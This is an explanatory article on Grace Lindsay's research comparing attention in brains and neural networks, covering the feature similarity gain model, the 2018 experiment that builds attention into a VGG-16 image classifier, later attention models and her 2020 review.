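# Grace Lindsay on attention in brains and in neural networks

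## Visual attention and the rule that Lindsay and Miller set out to test

Attention is the ability to process some information more fully than the rest. The eyes take in far more than the brain can analyse in detail, so a person looking for a phone on a cluttered table has to favour some of what is there. Psychologists have studied attention since the nineteenth century, and since about 2014 engineers have also used the word for certain mechanisms in artificial neural networks. Grace Lindsay, a computational neuroscientist, uses such networks as models of the brain and has written at length about how similar the two kinds of attention are.

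Lindsay earned her doctorate at Columbia University in the laboratory of the theoretical neuroscientist Ken Miller, then held a research fellowship at University College London, according to The Transmitter's profile *Grace Lindsay*. She started her own laboratory at New York University in the fall of 2022, according to the Lindsay Lab's *Team* page. In a paper published in 2018, she and Miller took a rule that physiologists had proposed for attention in monkeys and built it into an image-recognition network to see whether it would help.

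### Kinds of visual attention

A person can attend to a place, which is called spatial attention, or to a feature. Spatial attention is often visible to an observer because the eyes move. They jump several times a second, and each jump points the fovea, the small part of the retina with the sharpest vision, at a new spot. Psychologists call this overt attention. People can also keep their eyes on one point and attend to something off to the side, which is covert attention. Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, mentions that covert attention may be useful in social species because eye movements reveal what an animal knows and intends, which it is sometimes better to hide.

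Feature-based attention favours a colour, an orientation or a kind of object wherever it appears. Someone looking for a phone in a blue case, for example, can attend to blue without knowing where the phone is. Visual search like this usually combines feature-based and spatial attention, since attending to blue helps determine where the eyes go next.

Covert attention has no outward sign, so psychologists infer it from performance. In the method Posner (2014) describes using, the subject looked at a central point with a box on each side. One box changed in brightness as a cue, then an asterisk appeared as the target, and the subject pressed a key on seeing it. There was only one key, so a difference in reaction time could not come from choosing a response. In *Neural Systems Control of Spatial Orienting*, Posner, Cohen and Rafal inferred a covert shift of attention by comparing how efficiently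 people detected a target at the cued location and elsewhere. People do worse when the stimulus appears somewhere the cue did not indicate, and in some experiments worse than with no cue at all, so attending to one place impairs performance elsewhere. Cues can also direct attention to features. In one experiment that Lindsay cites, people attending to a particular orientation detected faint striped patterns at that orientation better than at any other.

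To find out what changes in the brain, physiologists record from single neurons while an animal, usually a macaque monkey, does a task like these. They keep the image the same and change only the cue. Each visual neuron has a receptive field, the patch of the visual field in which a stimulus can make it fire. When the cue directs attention to that patch, the neuron typically fires 20–30% more, with larger effects in later visual areas. Its firing also varies less from trial to trial, noise is less correlated between neighbouring neurons, and groups of neurons fire more synchronously. With feature-based attention, neurons that respond to the attended feature fire more and those that respond to very different features fire less, across the whole visual field.

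None of this establishes that the extra firing improves performance. The two occur together, and most such recordings can show only correlation. Lindsay and Miller (2018) took this problem as their starting point in *How biological attention mechanisms improve task performance in a large-scale visual system model*. Attention changes firing rates, noise and synchrony all at once, and experimenters can't hold all but one of them constant in a monkey's brain. Direct interventions help somewhat. Weak electrical stimulation of the frontal eye field, a region that controls eye movements, produces effects much like those of covert attention even when it is too weak to move the eyes. This is good evidence about where attention signals can start, but it does not settle which of the resulting changes in visual cortex improve performance.

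In a computer model, the experimenter can raise the activity of chosen units by a chosen amount, leave everything else unchanged, and count the correct answers. If performance improves about as much as it does in people and monkeys, then such changes in activity are enough to produce the improvement, at least in a system built like the model. How much this reveals about the brain depends on how closely the model resembles it.

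### A convolutional network as a stand-in for the visual system

Lindsay and Miller chose a convolutional neural network, or CNN, a type of network that engineers use to recognise objects in photographs. Its design goes back to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's discovery of two types of cell in the primary visual cortex (V1) of cats. Simple cells respond to a bar of a particular orientation at a particular spot. Complex cells also have a preferred orientation but tolerate small shifts in position, probably because each one collects input from several simple cells. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a working model that repeated this pair of operations many times, and modern CNNs keep the same plan.

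The 2018 paper used a network called VGG-16, which takes in an image of 224 by 224 pixels. A filter is a small grid of weights, here three by three, which the network applies at every position of the image. It multiplies the values under the grid by the weights, adds up the products and replaces any negative total with zero. The results form a feature map, a grid of units whose activity is high wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern. The first layer has 64 filters and so produces 64 feature maps. The second layer applies its own filters to those maps, and so on through 13 convolutional layers. At intervals, a pooling step keeps only the largest value in each two-by-two block, which shrinks the maps and makes the units less sensitive to position, like complex cells. By the thirteenth layer there are 512 maps of 14 by 14 units, with each unit responding to a large part of the image.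 Fully connected layers then use these maps to choose among 1,000 object categories. Training on labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection adjusts the weights, which nobody sets by hand, until the network's answers are mostly right.

The brain areas involved in recognising objects also form a chain, the ventral stream, which runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Along it, receptive fields grow and neurons respond to more complex features. These resemblances prove little, since engineers deliberately built the layers, the maps and the growing receptive fields into CNNs. Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, argues that the useful evidence comes from matches that nobody engineered.

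By 2018 there was a good deal of evidence that the layers of convolutional networks roughly correspond, in order, to stages of the visual system. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues showed the same images to macaques and to networks, and tried to predict the firing of real neurons from the activity of artificial units. The last layer of the network predicted IT best, and the layer before it predicted V4 best. Networks that were better at recognising objects were also better at predicting neurons, although no one had trained them to do so. In 2015 Umut Güçlü and Marcel van Gerven found in human brain scans that early convolutional layers best predicted activity in V1 and late ones best predicted activity in the lateral occipital area, an object-selective region. This correspondence allowed Lindsay and Miller to treat a change at a given layer as a change at a given stage of vision.

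By 2020, the limits of this likeness were fairly well known. Lindsay reports that noise, blur and occlusion usually hurt CNNs more than they hurt people, and that CNNs rely too much on texture and too little on shape. They confuse categories much as humans and monkeys do, but they can't be used to predict which individual images will cause trouble. In one set of tests from the psychology of vision, they resembled biological vision on about half. Even so, she concluded in 2020 that they were the best available models of the visual system. How much weight such models deserve is still disputed. In November 2026, Marc Coutanche objected in The Transmitter to calling artificial networks "model organisms", arguing that this could distort research funding and neglects what living species share through evolution.

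For a study of attention, the most awkward difference between a standard CNN and the brain is probably the CNN's lack of feedback. A standard CNN only passes signals forward, whereas attention in the brain seems to reach the visual areas through connections running back from the prefrontal cortex. Lindsay and Miller had to add the attention signal by hand. Their model is therefore useful for studying what such a signal does once it arrives, but much less so for studying how the brain delivers it.

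### The feature similarity gain model

The signal they put in came from work by Stefan Treue and Julio Martínez Trujillo, who recorded from the middle temporal area (MT) of macaques in the late 1990s. MT neurons respond to motion, and each fires most for one direction, called its preferred direction. The monkey kept its eyes on a central point while two patches of moving dots appeared, one inside the neuron's receptive field and one on the opposite side of the screen. In the key trials, the monkey attended to the patch outside the receptive field, while the patch inside always moved in the preferred direction. The neuron fired about 13% more when the attended patch also moved in the preferred direction than when it moved the opposite way. The stimulus in the receptive field and the attended location were the same in both cases, and only the attended direction differed.

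Treue and Martínez Trujillo proposed the feature similarity gain model in 1999. In this model, attention multiplies a neuron's activity, up or down, depending on how similar the attended feature is to the feature the neuron prefers. Location counts as another feature, so the same rule covers spatial and feature-based attention.

A rival interpretation, the feature-matching hypothesis, held that a neuron fires more whenever the stimulus in its receptive field matches what the animal is attending to. The first experiment could not rule this out. Martinez-Trujillo and Treue (2004), in *Feature-Based Attention Increases the Selectivity of Population Responses in Primate Visual Cortex*, found a case in which the two ideas lead to different predictions. Suppose a neuron prefers upward motion, but the dots in its receptive field are moving downward. If matching determines the response, the neuron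 should fire more when the monkey attends to downward motion elsewhere. If the neuron's own preference determines it, the neuron should fire more when the monkey attends to upward motion, even though nothing in its receptive field is moving up.

Across 135 neurons, the effect of attention depended on each neuron's preferred direction. Switching attention from the anti-preferred to the preferred direction raised responses by 12% when the dots in the receptive field moved in the preferred direction and by 13% when they moved in the opposite one. The closeness of these figures is also the evidence that the effect is multiplicative, meaning that attention scales whatever response the stimulus produces by the same factor. In a second experiment, the researchers compared attention to various directions with a neutral task at the centre of the screen. Attending to the preferred direction raised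 firing by 7%, attending to a direction about 90 degrees away made no difference, and attending to the opposite direction lowered firing by 12%.

As Lindsay and Miller point out, these are averages over many neurons. Individual cells follow the rule less closely. In recordings that Leonardo Chelazzi and colleagues published in 1998, the correlation between a cell's tuning and the effect of attention on it was 0.52, which accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between cells. Some of the rest is presumably noise, but something other than the cell's preference could also contribute.

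Later work has raised further complications for the rule. It gives the biggest boost to neurons tuned exactly to the target, which may be a poor strategy when the distractors look much like the target. A neuron that fires most for upward motion hardly distinguishes upward from slightly off upward, while a neuron tuned some way to one side distinguishes them much better because both fall on the steep part of its response curve. *Strategic deployment of feature-based attentional gain in primate visual cortex* (2019) builds on evidence that boosting these off-target neurons can work better in such cases. For motion, *Attention to visual motion suppresses neuronal and behavioral sensitivity in nearby feature space* (2022) reports suppression close to the attended feature, where the 1999 rule would predict a slightly weaker boost. For objects, *Attention modulates human visual responses to objects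 by tuning sharpening* (2024) favours a narrowing of each neuron's tuning over multiplication. Results from the early visual areas V1 to V3 fit the rule better. *Attention Alters Population Spatial Frequency Tuning* (2025) found that when people attended to stripes of a certain fineness, the preferences of small patches of cortex shifted towards that fineness, roughly as expected if the best-matched neurons gained most.

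Lindsay and Miller wanted to know how the rule would affect performance if it were true, so they needed to state it quantitatively. They did not need it to be a final account of the brain.

### The rule as a formula

The first number is the tuning value, a measure of how strongly a feature map prefers a category. Lindsay and Miller showed the network 35 photographs from each of 20 categories, such as toasters, padlocks and artichokes, and recorded each feature map's response to each photograph, averaged over all the units in the map. The tuning value *f* of a map for a category is then:

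*f* = (mean response to the category − mean response to all 700 images) ÷ standard deviation of the responses to all 700 images

Suppose a map has a mean response of 10 over all the images, with a standard deviation of 5, and a mean response of 11.9 to toasters. Its tuning value for toasters is (11.9 − 10) ÷ 5, or 0.38. The value is negative if a map's mean response to toasters is lower than its mean response over all the images.

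To make the network attend to a category, Lindsay and Miller multiplied the activity of each unit by a factor that depends on its map's tuning value:

*x* = (1 + *βf*) × [*I*]₊

Here *x* is the unit's activity and *I* is its input from the layer below. The brackets with the plus sign stand for the usual CNN step of replacing negative inputs with zero. *β* is the strength of attention, and when it is zero, the factor is 1 and the network runs as normal.

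A strength of 0.75 multiplies the activity of a map with a tuning value of +0.38 by 1 + 0.75 × 0.38, or 1.285. For a map with a tuning value of −0.38, the factor is 0.715. If one unit in each map had an activity of 10, their activities become 12.85 and 7.15, so the unit in the toaster-preferring map is about 1.8 times as active as the other. A map with a tuning value of zero does not change. The example is realistic because 0.38 is the average size of the tuning values in the network.

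Every unit in a feature map gets the same factor, whichever part of the image it covers, because feature-based attention in the brain acts across the whole visual field. For spatial attention, Lindsay and Miller kept the formula but replaced the tuning value with +1 for units in the attended quarter of the image and −1 for units everywhere else. The formula assumes that attention multiplies activity rather than adding to it, and that it suppresses neurons that prefer something else. Physiologists still debate both assumptions. The formula also does not specify how strong attention should be or which of the 13 layers it should be applied to.

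## The 2018 experiment with attention in an image-recognition network

Lindsay and Miller wanted to learn where in the network attention helps most and how strong it should be. They needed a task on which VGG-16 did badly, so that attention had room to improve its performance. The network does well on photographs of single objects, so they tested it on pictures that contained several.

### Finding one object among several

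They replaced the last layer of the trained network with 20 yes-or-no classifiers, one per category. The toaster classifier, for example, determined only whether a toaster was present. They trained each classifier on the 35 photographs that had supplied its category's tuning values and on 35 photographs of other things.

The test images were harder than any used in this training. "Merged" images were two photographs overlaid like a double exposure, and "array" images were four shrunken photographs in a two-by-two grid. For each category, half of the test images contained an example of that category, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Without attention, the network scored 64.4% on merged images and 55.6% on arrays.

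Lindsay and Miller then scaled the feature maps of one layer at a time according to the maps' tuning values for the target category. At the thirteenth and last convolutional layer, this raised accuracy by 18.8 percentage points on merged images and 22.8 on arrays, to about 83% and 78%. Gains were smaller at earlier layers. The trend was similar when the network had to detect stripes of a given orientation, with the largest gain, 14.4 points, at layer 10. Tuning for orientation is sharpest in the middle layers, so sharper tuning alone doesn't explain the larger gains at late layers. The result also fits the larger effects of attention in later visual areas of the brain.

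These gains are best cases, because Lindsay and Miller tried a range of strengths for each layer and category and reported the one that worked best. The range included zero, so attention could never appear to do harm. The reviewers, whose requests eLife published along with the replies, raised the possibility that trying many strengths and keeping the best would improve the scores whatever the pattern of scaling. Lindsay and Miller added a control in which every feature map had the same tuning value, and this uniform scaling did not improve performance. Reversing the sign of the tuning values made performance worse. The pattern of changes therefore matters, but an attention signal whose strength is fixed in advance would probably produce smaller gains.

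### Comparison with people and monkeys

In a yes-or-no test, a yes is a hit if the object is there and a false alarm if it isn't. Moderate attention at layer 13 raised hits a good deal and false alarms only a little. As attention grew stronger, false alarms caught up, and accuracy eventually fell.

Lindsay and Miller found a similar effect in most of the six experiments they collected from four earlier studies, where a cue raised both hits and false alarms. Five of the experiments tested people and one tested macaques. In two of them, by Gary Lupyan and Emily Ward, people heard either the name of a category or meaningless noise, then looked at a picture shown to one eye while a pattern shown to the other eye interfered with it.

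Lindsay and Miller then estimated how large a change in activity the model would need to match this behaviour. They plotted the model's hits against its false alarms at each strength of attention and took the strength at the point nearest each experimental result. For the four human experiments most like the merged-image task, the strength averaged 0.37 without a cue and 0.51 with one. Multiplying the difference by the average size of the tuning values, 0.38, gives a change in activity of about 5%, close to the 7% that Martinez-Trujillo and Treue measured in monkeys.

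The best performance at late layers required a much larger change in activity, averaging 28.5%, at a strength of about 0.75. But the baseline for that figure is no attention at all, which is probably closer to passive viewing or anaesthesia than to a monkey doing a neutral task.

Only the macaque experiment measured behaviour and firing in the same animals, and the model matches its results less well. The monkeys had to report a change in the orientation of one of two patterns. Reproducing their improvement between low and medium attention takes a change of roughly 12% in the model's activity, but firing rates in V4 rose by only 3.6%. Lindsay and Miller suggest that reduced correlations between neurons, or changes in other areas, could account for the rest of the improvement.

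The reviewers asked whether such magnitudes can be compared. In reply, Lindsay and Miller defended only the order-of-magnitude claim that the changes the model needs are "neither absurdly large nor absurdly small", which seems to be about as much as the numbers support.

### Lower thresholds and better discrimination

There are two ways for a cue to improve yes-or-no answers. It can raise sensitivity, which is how well responses to images with the target stand apart from responses to images without it. It can also lower the criterion, the amount of evidence that a yes requires. If *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, then:

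sensitivity = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

Suppose a classifier has a hit rate of 16% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. Its sensitivity is about 1, and it has a strict criterion of about 1.5. If the criterion drops to zero and sensitivity stays the same, hits rise to 69% and false alarms to 31%. Accuracy rises from 57% to 69%, although the classifier is no better at telling the two kinds of image apart.

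To separate the two effects, Lindsay and Miller had the network detect a given orientation in a given quarter of the image, with attention to the orientation, the quarter or both. Each kind of attention affected both measures, but feature-based attention lowered the criterion more and spatial attention raised sensitivity more. This is because attending to an orientation pushes the network's response to every image towards that orientation, even when the image lacks it, while attending to a place amplifies the differences between whatever is there.

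The reviewers saw a contradiction, because hits that rise faster than false alarms suggest better sensitivity. Lindsay and Miller answered that a falling criterion can produce the same pattern if it starts out strict, as in the example above. The network's criterion probably started out strict, since most of its errors were misses. Some of the reported gain must then come from loosening the criterion of classifiers that were trained on single-object photographs and were too strict for cluttered images. Loosening can't explain all of the gain, because when Lindsay and Miller lowered the threshold of the final classifiers directly, without attention, they got a worse trade-off between hits and false alarms than attention at layer 13 gave.

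A physiological result from 2015 fits the model less well. Thomas Luo and John Maunsell used rewards to make monkeys change either their sensitivity or their criterion, and V4 activity differed only with sensitivity. Lindsay and Miller respond that V4 may still influence the criterion, but that other areas cancel this influence when the rewards require it. This is possible, but the model has no such areas, so it can't be used to test the idea.

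### Why the best-tuned units are not always the most useful

The feature similarity gain model is based on the assumption that the best-tuned neurons are the ones worth boosting. Checking this requires knowing what each neuron contributes to the final decision, which is hard to determine in a monkey but takes only a standard calculation in a network.

Engineers train networks with backpropagation, an algorithm that calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error. Lindsay and Miller used it to calculate how a small change in each unit's activity would affect the error. They averaged the results over all the units in a feature map and over many images to get the map's gradient value for a category. A positive value means that more activity in the map would push the network towards the right answer, and a negative value means that less activity would.

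A tuning value therefore describes what makes a map respond, while a gradient value describes how that response affects the network's answer. The two were only loosely correlated, at about 0.2 in the early layers and about 0.5 in the late ones. Even in the last four layers, some maps that strongly preferred a category had gradient values near or below zero. For instance, a map might respond to toasters because they are shiny, but if later layers use shininess as evidence for something else, boosting that map would make toasters harder to detect.

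Lindsay and Miller next replaced the tuning values in the attention formula with gradient values. In the last layers, the two versions reached the same peak performance. In the middle of the network, gradient values did significantly better, at layers 5 to 8 for merged images and 5 to 9 for arrays. For oriented stripes, the advantage was significant only at layer 7. Gradient values should do well because they are calculated for the same task on which the network is tested, but this doesn't explain why tuning values do so much worse in the middle layers than in the last ones.

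Lindsay and Miller applied attention at one layer and recorded activity at the others, using the analysis that Martinez-Trujillo and Treue had used on monkeys. At the layer where they applied tuning-based attention, the maps that preferred the attended orientation gained most, as the formula guarantees. This pattern faded in later layers. Boosting the maps that prefer vertical stripes at layer 6 doesn't necessarily boost those with the same preference at layer 8, because maps don't connect only to maps that share their preference. Attention at an early layer could even counteract attention at a later one.

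Gradient-based attention produced the reverse. The changes did not look much like feature similarity gain at the layer where Lindsay and Miller applied it, but the resemblance grew in later layers and was clear by the last one.

This complicates the interpretation of recordings from real brains. Feature similarity gain in V4 may come from a signal that arrived there and followed the neurons' tuning, or it may be the after-effect of a different signal that arrived earlier. The old dispute with the feature-matching hypothesis may have a similar explanation. As little as one layer after attention was applied, some of the network's feature maps began to respond more whenever the image matched the attended orientation, whatever orientation they preferred, so both sides could have been right about the neurons they recorded.

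### One cue, two tasks

Lindsay and Miller proposed an experiment to separate the two accounts. A cue tells an animal which orientation to attend to, and the animal then sees two striped patches that differ in colour and orientation. In one task it reports whether the cued orientation is present, and in the other it reports the colour of the patch with that orientation. The experimenter records from the same neurons throughout.

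If attention follows tuning, it should change each neuron's activity in the same way in both tasks, because the attended orientation is the same. If it follows something like gradient values, the changes should differ, because detecting vertical stripes and naming their colour are helped by different activity. In the network, the gradient values for the two tasks were essentially uncorrelated.

Existing recordings are consistent with either outcome. Many studies test only a neuron's most and least preferred stimuli, which reveals little about how closely attention follows tuning for the stimuli in between. Douglas Ruff and Richard Born compared attention's effects with tuning cell by cell in 2015 and found only a relatively weak correlation. A difference between the tasks would be strong evidence against a pure tuning rule. It would be weaker evidence for gradients in particular, since any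 signal that depends on the task as well as the cue would produce some difference.

### How a brain could deliver the signal

The reviewers found gradient-based attention hard to defend biologically. Backpropagation has access to every connection in the network, and they asked how the brain's decision-making areas could obtain the same information. Lindsay and Miller replied that ordinary learning at synapses might be enough. A feedback connection from a neuron in a higher area to one in a lower area might grow stronger whenever the lower neuron's firing helps make the higher one fire. The higher neuron would then gradually acquire feedback to the cells that drive it, which are roughly the cells a gradient would pick out. They added that it is harder to see how feedback could learn to find neurons by their tuning, since how a cell responds to images is a poor guide to its effect on the cells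 above it. The argument is reasonable, but they did not simulate the learning.

Lindsay and Miller acknowledge other limits themselves. VGG-16 has no recurrent connections, so its activity can't settle over time. Its units also have no random noise, so the experiment can't test some physiologists' view that attention improves performance more by reducing correlated noise than by changing firing rates. Lindsay and Miller point out that showing an object alongside many different others creates a kind of structured variability, but this is not a substitute for noise inside the network. Spiking networks are one way to include such noise. *Leveraging Spiking Deep Neural Networks to Understand the Neural Mechanisms*, by Sörensen, Zambrano and colleagues, compares noise suppression with two forms of gain in a visual search task.

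### Later models

Lindsay and Miller studied recurrence and noise in a circuit model they built with D. W. Rubin, which the Zuckerman Institute's *Research Interests* lists as a preprint from July 2020. The circuit consists of pairs of excitatory and inhibitory neurons with strong connections among them. Each neuron's output grows faster than its input, and inhibition keeps the excitation from growing out of control. The model represents attention only as a small extra input to the excitatory neurons that respond most strongly to the attended stimulus.

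This simple addition makes the circuit produce much of what physiologists observe. Extra input raises the response of an active neuron more than that of a quiet one, so the effect is close to multiplication. Neurons that prefer other stimuli fire less, because the favoured neurons suppress them through local connections. Variability and noise correlations also fall. When the modellers placed the circuit inside a small convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, attention improved the network's detection of a digit in an image of two overlaid digits.

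An additive signal can thus produce the multiplication and suppression that were assumed in the 2018 formula, which requires less of feedback from the frontal cortex. The signal must still reach the right neurons, and the modellers again chose these by tuning, so the circuit does not help settle whether tuning or gradients are the better way to choose them. They also left noise out of the version that detected digits, so they did not test whether less noisy neurons improve performance there.

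A network can also learn its own attention signal. Hu and Jacobs (2025), in *A Neural Network Model of Spatial and Feature-Based Attention*, trained one network to control the feature maps of another. The second network could already recognise single digits, and its weights stayed fixed. Given two digits and an instruction to name the one on the left or right, it scored about 40% alone and 94% with the learned control. When the instruction specified a group of digits (0 to 4, or 5 to 9), accuracy rose from 35% to 91%. A network can evidently learn useful attention signals from errors on the task, without anyone measuring tuning. But the second result is less like feature-based attention than it sounds, because the controlling network also received the image and could find the right digit, then suppress the other one's location.

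Other work casts doubt on how much can be inferred from behaviour. In 2024 Srivastava, Wang and Eckstein, in *Emergent human-like covert attention in feedforward convolutional neural networks*, reported that networks with no attention mechanism can produce the cueing effects that psychologists treat as a sign of covert attention. The networks learned to detect a target, a tilted line, on the left or right of an image. A box also appeared on one side, and when there was a target, it was inside the box 80% of the time. After training, the networks detected targets better at the boxed location.

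In their 2025 paper, *Emergent neuronal mechanisms mediating covert attention in convolutional neural networks*, Srivastava, Wang and Eckstein examined why by characterising every unit in ten such networks, 1.8 million according to UC Santa Barbara's *AI helps explain how covert attention works and uncovers new neuron types*. Some units responded more to a target inside the box, as neurons in monkeys do. Others were unfamiliar, such as "location-opponent" units, which were excited by a cue and target on one side and inhibited by them on the other. The researchers then found location-opponent cells in earlier recordings from the mouse superior colliculus, a midbrain structure. One type of unit common to the networks did not turn up in the mice.

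In their commentary *How attention-like behavior emerges in an artificial neural network*, Chapman and Denison (2025) trace the cueing effect to learned statistics. Since targets usually came with a box, training produced units that respond to the combination of target and box. Those units help only when the target is in the box. They doubt that this explains most human attention. Someone waiting for a hired car can learn its colour and start looking for that colour at once, without training. People also do better at a cued place even when a second cue, shown afterwards, tells them with certainty which item to report. Nothing in that task would train a network to use the first cue.

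For Lindsay and Miller, this means that a cueing effect on its own is poor evidence for an attention signal that changes the gain of neurons. Their finding that such a signal is sufficient to improve performance still stands, but the signal isn't always necessary. The human data they used are less vulnerable to this problem than most, because the cue in Lupyan and Ward's experiments was a spoken word that came before the picture. Units that respond to a cue and a target in the same image could not explain its effect.

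Salehi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating*, built the most complete of the recent models. It adds the missing feedback by pairing a pathway that extracts features from the image with another that runs back down from the top. The network processes each image several times. On each pass, the downward pathway produces a map for every layer, and on the next pass these maps multiply the activity of the feature units. Training adjusts both pathways together, so nobody specifies which units attention should boost.

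One version of the network handled seven tasks with digits. In one of these, it searched for a named digit and classified it correctly 89% of the time. Separately trained versions had some of the same weaknesses as people. With seven distractors on the screen, a pattern had to rotate by 10.0 degrees for the network to detect the change half the time, compared with 7.9 degrees with no distractors. When the task was to follow one of two curves, units in the first layer responded more if their curve was the target, as neurons in V1 of macaques do. The effect was larger in the model, with a median modulation index of 0.43 compared with 0.27 in the monkeys.

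Salehi and colleagues also found that attention scaled their units' tuning curves without changing the curves' width or preferred orientation, and they count this as an emergent match to recordings from V4. The match is weaker than it appears, because the designers built the downward pathway to act by multiplication. The network learned where to apply the multiplication, but it did so through backpropagation and partly from outlines of the target objects, which, as Salehi and colleagues acknowledge, have no direct counterpart in an animal's experience.

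The model removes the objection that useful attention depends on an experimenter adding the signal by hand. It also learns to modulate its first layer, which suggests that the 2018 result on early layers reflects a limitation of the tuning rule more than of early attention itself. The model can't offer independent evidence on the choice between tuning and gradients, because its training uses gradients from the start. Salehi and colleagues predict that neurons in early and middle visual areas will keep fairly stable tuning when an animal switches between spatial cueing and search for a feature. That could hold under either account, because a neuron's preferences may stay the same while the task determines how much attention boosts it. Lindsay and Miller's two-task experiment would measure the boost rather than the preferences.

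## The 2020 review of attention in brains and machines

Lindsay and Miller took their form of attention from physiology. It was often unclear how the mechanisms that engineers called attention related to the brain, and Lindsay took up that question in her 2020 review. She wrote it mainly to tell machine learning researchers how psychologists and neuroscientists think about attention, in case some of their ideas were worth borrowing. She also wanted people who study the brain to see how engineers had used the idea.

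### A definition and its critics

To compare attention in brains and machines, Lindsay defines it as "the flexible control of limited computational resources". The definition doesn't mention consciousness or neurons, so it can apply to machines as well as brains.

Some psychologists doubt that any definition will work. William James wrote in 1890 that everyone knows what attention is. Hommel, Chapman and colleagues (2019), in *No one knows what attention is*, answered that the word covers too many abilities, from searching for an object to doing two tasks at once, for a single set of mechanisms to produce them all. They also objected that psychologists use the word both for what needs explaining and for the explanation. For example, people are said to detect a cued target faster because they attend to it, but the evidence that they attend to it is that they detect it faster. Hommel and colleagues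 also found no clean boundary between attention and intention. Neurons in the posterior parietal cortex reflect both where an animal is attending and what movement it is planning, and researchers have argued for more than forty years about which of the two the area is for. Hommel and colleagues would stop using "attention" as the name of a system in the brain and study the various processes of selection instead.

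Lindsay cites their paper and agrees that attention is "far from a clear or unified concept". She claims only that the things people call attention share a core. How informative that claim is depends on what her definition excludes.

Lindsay's definition excludes the way light receptors in the retina select certain wavelengths, because nothing adjusts the receptors' selectivity to suit the situation. The entry on attention in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also points out that this selection isn't attention. Lindsay's definition rules out the filters of a trained CNN too, since they stay the same whatever the task.

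Lindsay's definition of attention as the flexible control of limited computational resources is broad. It covers an operating system that divides processor time among programs, which few psychologists would call attention. Lindsay also counts networks that switch tasks by changing a few parameters, although their designers don't always use the word. The encyclopedia entry favours a narrower definition, in which attention is a subject's mental selection of a target in order to respond to it. This would exclude the operating system, but probably also most of the networks Lindsay wanted to discuss. Her definition is more useful for a comparison, as long as nobody assumes that two mechanisms work alike because they both satisfy it.

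Her usage isn't entirely consistent either. She defines attention as the control of a resource, yet she also calls covert spatial attention "a limited resource", which is close to the confusion that Hommel and colleagues complain about. The dispute continued in May 2024, when five speakers debated the concept at the Vision Sciences Society symposium *Attention* (2024). Two argued that scientists might be better off without it, and three wanted to keep it, with varying amounts of revision.

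*The Ecological View of Selective Attention* also casts doubt on the word "limited". It argues that eyes and brains evolved together, so the eyes should not deliver more than the brain can use, and that selecting may use more energy than it saves. In *Attention enables flexible energy-efficient vision*, Butkus, Ying and Kriegeskorte (2026) tested the question of energy in a model. They trained a convolutional network to find a digit among letters while using little energy, and they included the energy used by the part of the network that controls attention. Attention still made the network substantially more efficient. The energy figures in a model are its designers' estimates, but the result shows that attention can save more energy than its control uses.

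### Kinds of attention in the brain

The most general kind of attention in Lindsay's classification is arousal, or how alert an animal is. Drowsy people asked to keep a ball within one region of a screen do it badly for long spells, though reward, novelty or stress can improve their performance. On difficult tasks, performance peaks at a medium level of arousal and then declines, a relationship known as the Yerkes–Dodson curve. A group of cells in the brain stem contributes to arousal by releasing norepinephrine across much of the brain.

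Sensory attention includes the spatial and feature-based attention that Lindsay and Miller modelled, and their equivalents in other senses. At a crowded party, a listener can follow one voice, partly by its pitch. People who know which taste to expect can detect it at a lower concentration. Sensory attention can be bottom-up, as when a single red shape among black ones draws the eye whatever the viewer is trying to do. It can also be top-down, when a signal from later or more abstract stages changes earlier processing to suit the current goal. Lindsay uses this distinction to judge how brain-like a machine's attention is.

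Executive control is the choice among goals and tasks, which neuroscientists usually attribute to the prefrontal cortex. Lindsay suggests thinking of attention as the output of executive control. People do worse on the trials just after they switch tasks, and the drop in performance seems to be larger when both tasks use the same sense.

The last kind concerns memory. In one experiment, people watched a stream of red and green shapes and attended to one colour. Unknown to them, certain sets of three shapes tended to appear close together. Afterwards, these sets seemed familiar only if they had been in the attended colour. But attention isn't strictly necessary for learning. In another experiment, people worked on a letter task while dots too faint to notice drifted in the background, and later became better at judging the direction that had accompanied the target letters.

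### Attention in a translation network

Engineers used one of the early forms of attention for translation. Neural translation systems in 2014 had an encoder, which turned the source sentence into a vector (a list of numbers), and a decoder, which wrote the translation from that vector one word at a time. The vector had the same length whether the sentence had five words or fifty, and the systems translated long sentences badly. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the fixed length was the cause. They had the encoder keep a separate vector for each source word, and each vector also carried information about the surrounding words. The decoder then made a new combination of these vectors before writing each word.

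It begins by giving every source word a score:

*e*ⱼ = *a*(*s*, *h*ⱼ)

Here *h*ⱼ is the vector for source word *j*, and *s* is the decoder's current state, which depends on what it has written so far. The function *a* is a small neural network that learns along with everything else. A function called softmax converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

*α*ⱼ = exp(*e*ⱼ) ÷ [exp(*e*₁) + exp(*e*₂) + … + exp(*e*ₙ)]

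The weighted sum of the word vectors is the context vector, which the decoder uses to choose its next word:

*c* = *α*₁*h*₁ + *α*₂*h*₂ + … + *α*ₙ*h*ₙ

The phrase "European Economic Area" becomes "zone économique européenne" in French, with the words in reverse order. To write "zone", the decoder relies mostly on "Area". If it gives "Area" a score of 2, "Economic" 1 and "European" 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first numbers in the three word vectors are 10, 5 and 0, the first number in the context vector is about 7.9. After the decoder writes "zone", its state and the scores change, and "Economic" can get the largest weight. The trained network did much the same with this phrase: its weights jumped ahead to "Area" and then moved back one word at a time.

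Bahdanau and colleagues measured quality with BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation matches human ones. Their network scored 26.8, compared with 17.8 for a network without attention trained on sentences of the same lengths. It did no worse on sentences of fifty words or more than on shorter ones. Attention may not explain the whole improvement, because the new encoder also read each sentence in both directions.

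Lindsay finds this mechanism somewhat like biological attention because it is flexible and depends on context. The encoded sentence stays the same, but the weight on each part changes with what the decoder needs, which resembles a top-down signal. She considers it closer to biological attention than self-attention, the mechanism in transformers by which the elements of a sequence weight one another. Softmax also makes the words compete, since a larger weight for one leaves less for the rest.

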